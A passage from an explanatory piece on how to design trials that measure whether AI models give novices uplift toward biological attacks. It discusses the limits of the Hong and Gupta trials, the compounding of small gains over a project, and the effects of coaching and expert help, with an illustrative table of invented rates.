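None of these volunteers wanted to hurt anyone. Gupta and colleagues gave theirs a page about an imaginary attacker's life and motives, but reading it can't make a volunteer as persistent as someone who has decided to kill. Real attackers may also have more time. But they have to obtain equipment and materials without being noticed, which Hong's participants did not have to do, and many would be less educated than university students.

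These differences matter for uplift only if they change the gap between the groups with and without a model. An equipped laboratory helps both groups, but it also spares them the work of setting one up, so the trial can't show whether a model would have helped with that.

Gupta and colleagues left out people with more expertise, partly because their existing skill would inflate the measured effect, although a comparison group of equally skilled people would prevent that. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed how much models helped with growing cells, but none of their participants had much laboratory experience.

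### Better models and longer projects

Hong's participants used mid-2025 models, and had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case or the effect of models with more elaborate scaffolds. A trial of novices with chatbots also would not measure the effects of coding agents. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly do some biological design work by themselves, and that experts can use them to test far more designs than before.

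Small gains can also compound over a long project, as with the 32-step attack. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of six independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all six by about eight. Hong's trial showed no sign of this compounding. The pooled analysis estimated the uplift for the three core tasks together at 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

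### Training and expert help as compensation

More training in using models might have changed Hong's result. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of struggling cells might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But the people who used models most were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use would probably not be enough.

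Coaching trial participants is a reasonable way to make up for their limited practice when the real attacker would have time to learn. Someone who works with a model for a year will probably get better at using it, and a few days of coaching could replace some of that practice. The same coaching would overstate the danger from a novice who would give up after two weeks.

Expert help is harder to justify. It is realistic for a group that could recruit a biologist, but it gives a lone novice the expertise that the model is supposed to replace. At Los Alamos, experts advised stuck participants in both groups, so, as Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show how well people would have done without a model. The advice could reduce the measured uplift by helping people who had no model, or increase it by correcting the model's mistakes.

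A trial could measure the effect of help by giving it to half of each group. With invented success rates, the results might look like this:

| | Internet only | Internet and model |
|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 5% | 7% |
| Coaching | 8% | 24% |

Here the model adds two percentage points for people without coaching and 16 for people with it. A developer worried about impatient novices would use the first figure, and one worried about attackers with time to practise would use the second. The drawback is that if Hong's 153 participants were split into four groups, a 5% success rate would mean about two successes in a group, so the trial would need many more volunteers or would have to compare how far each person got.
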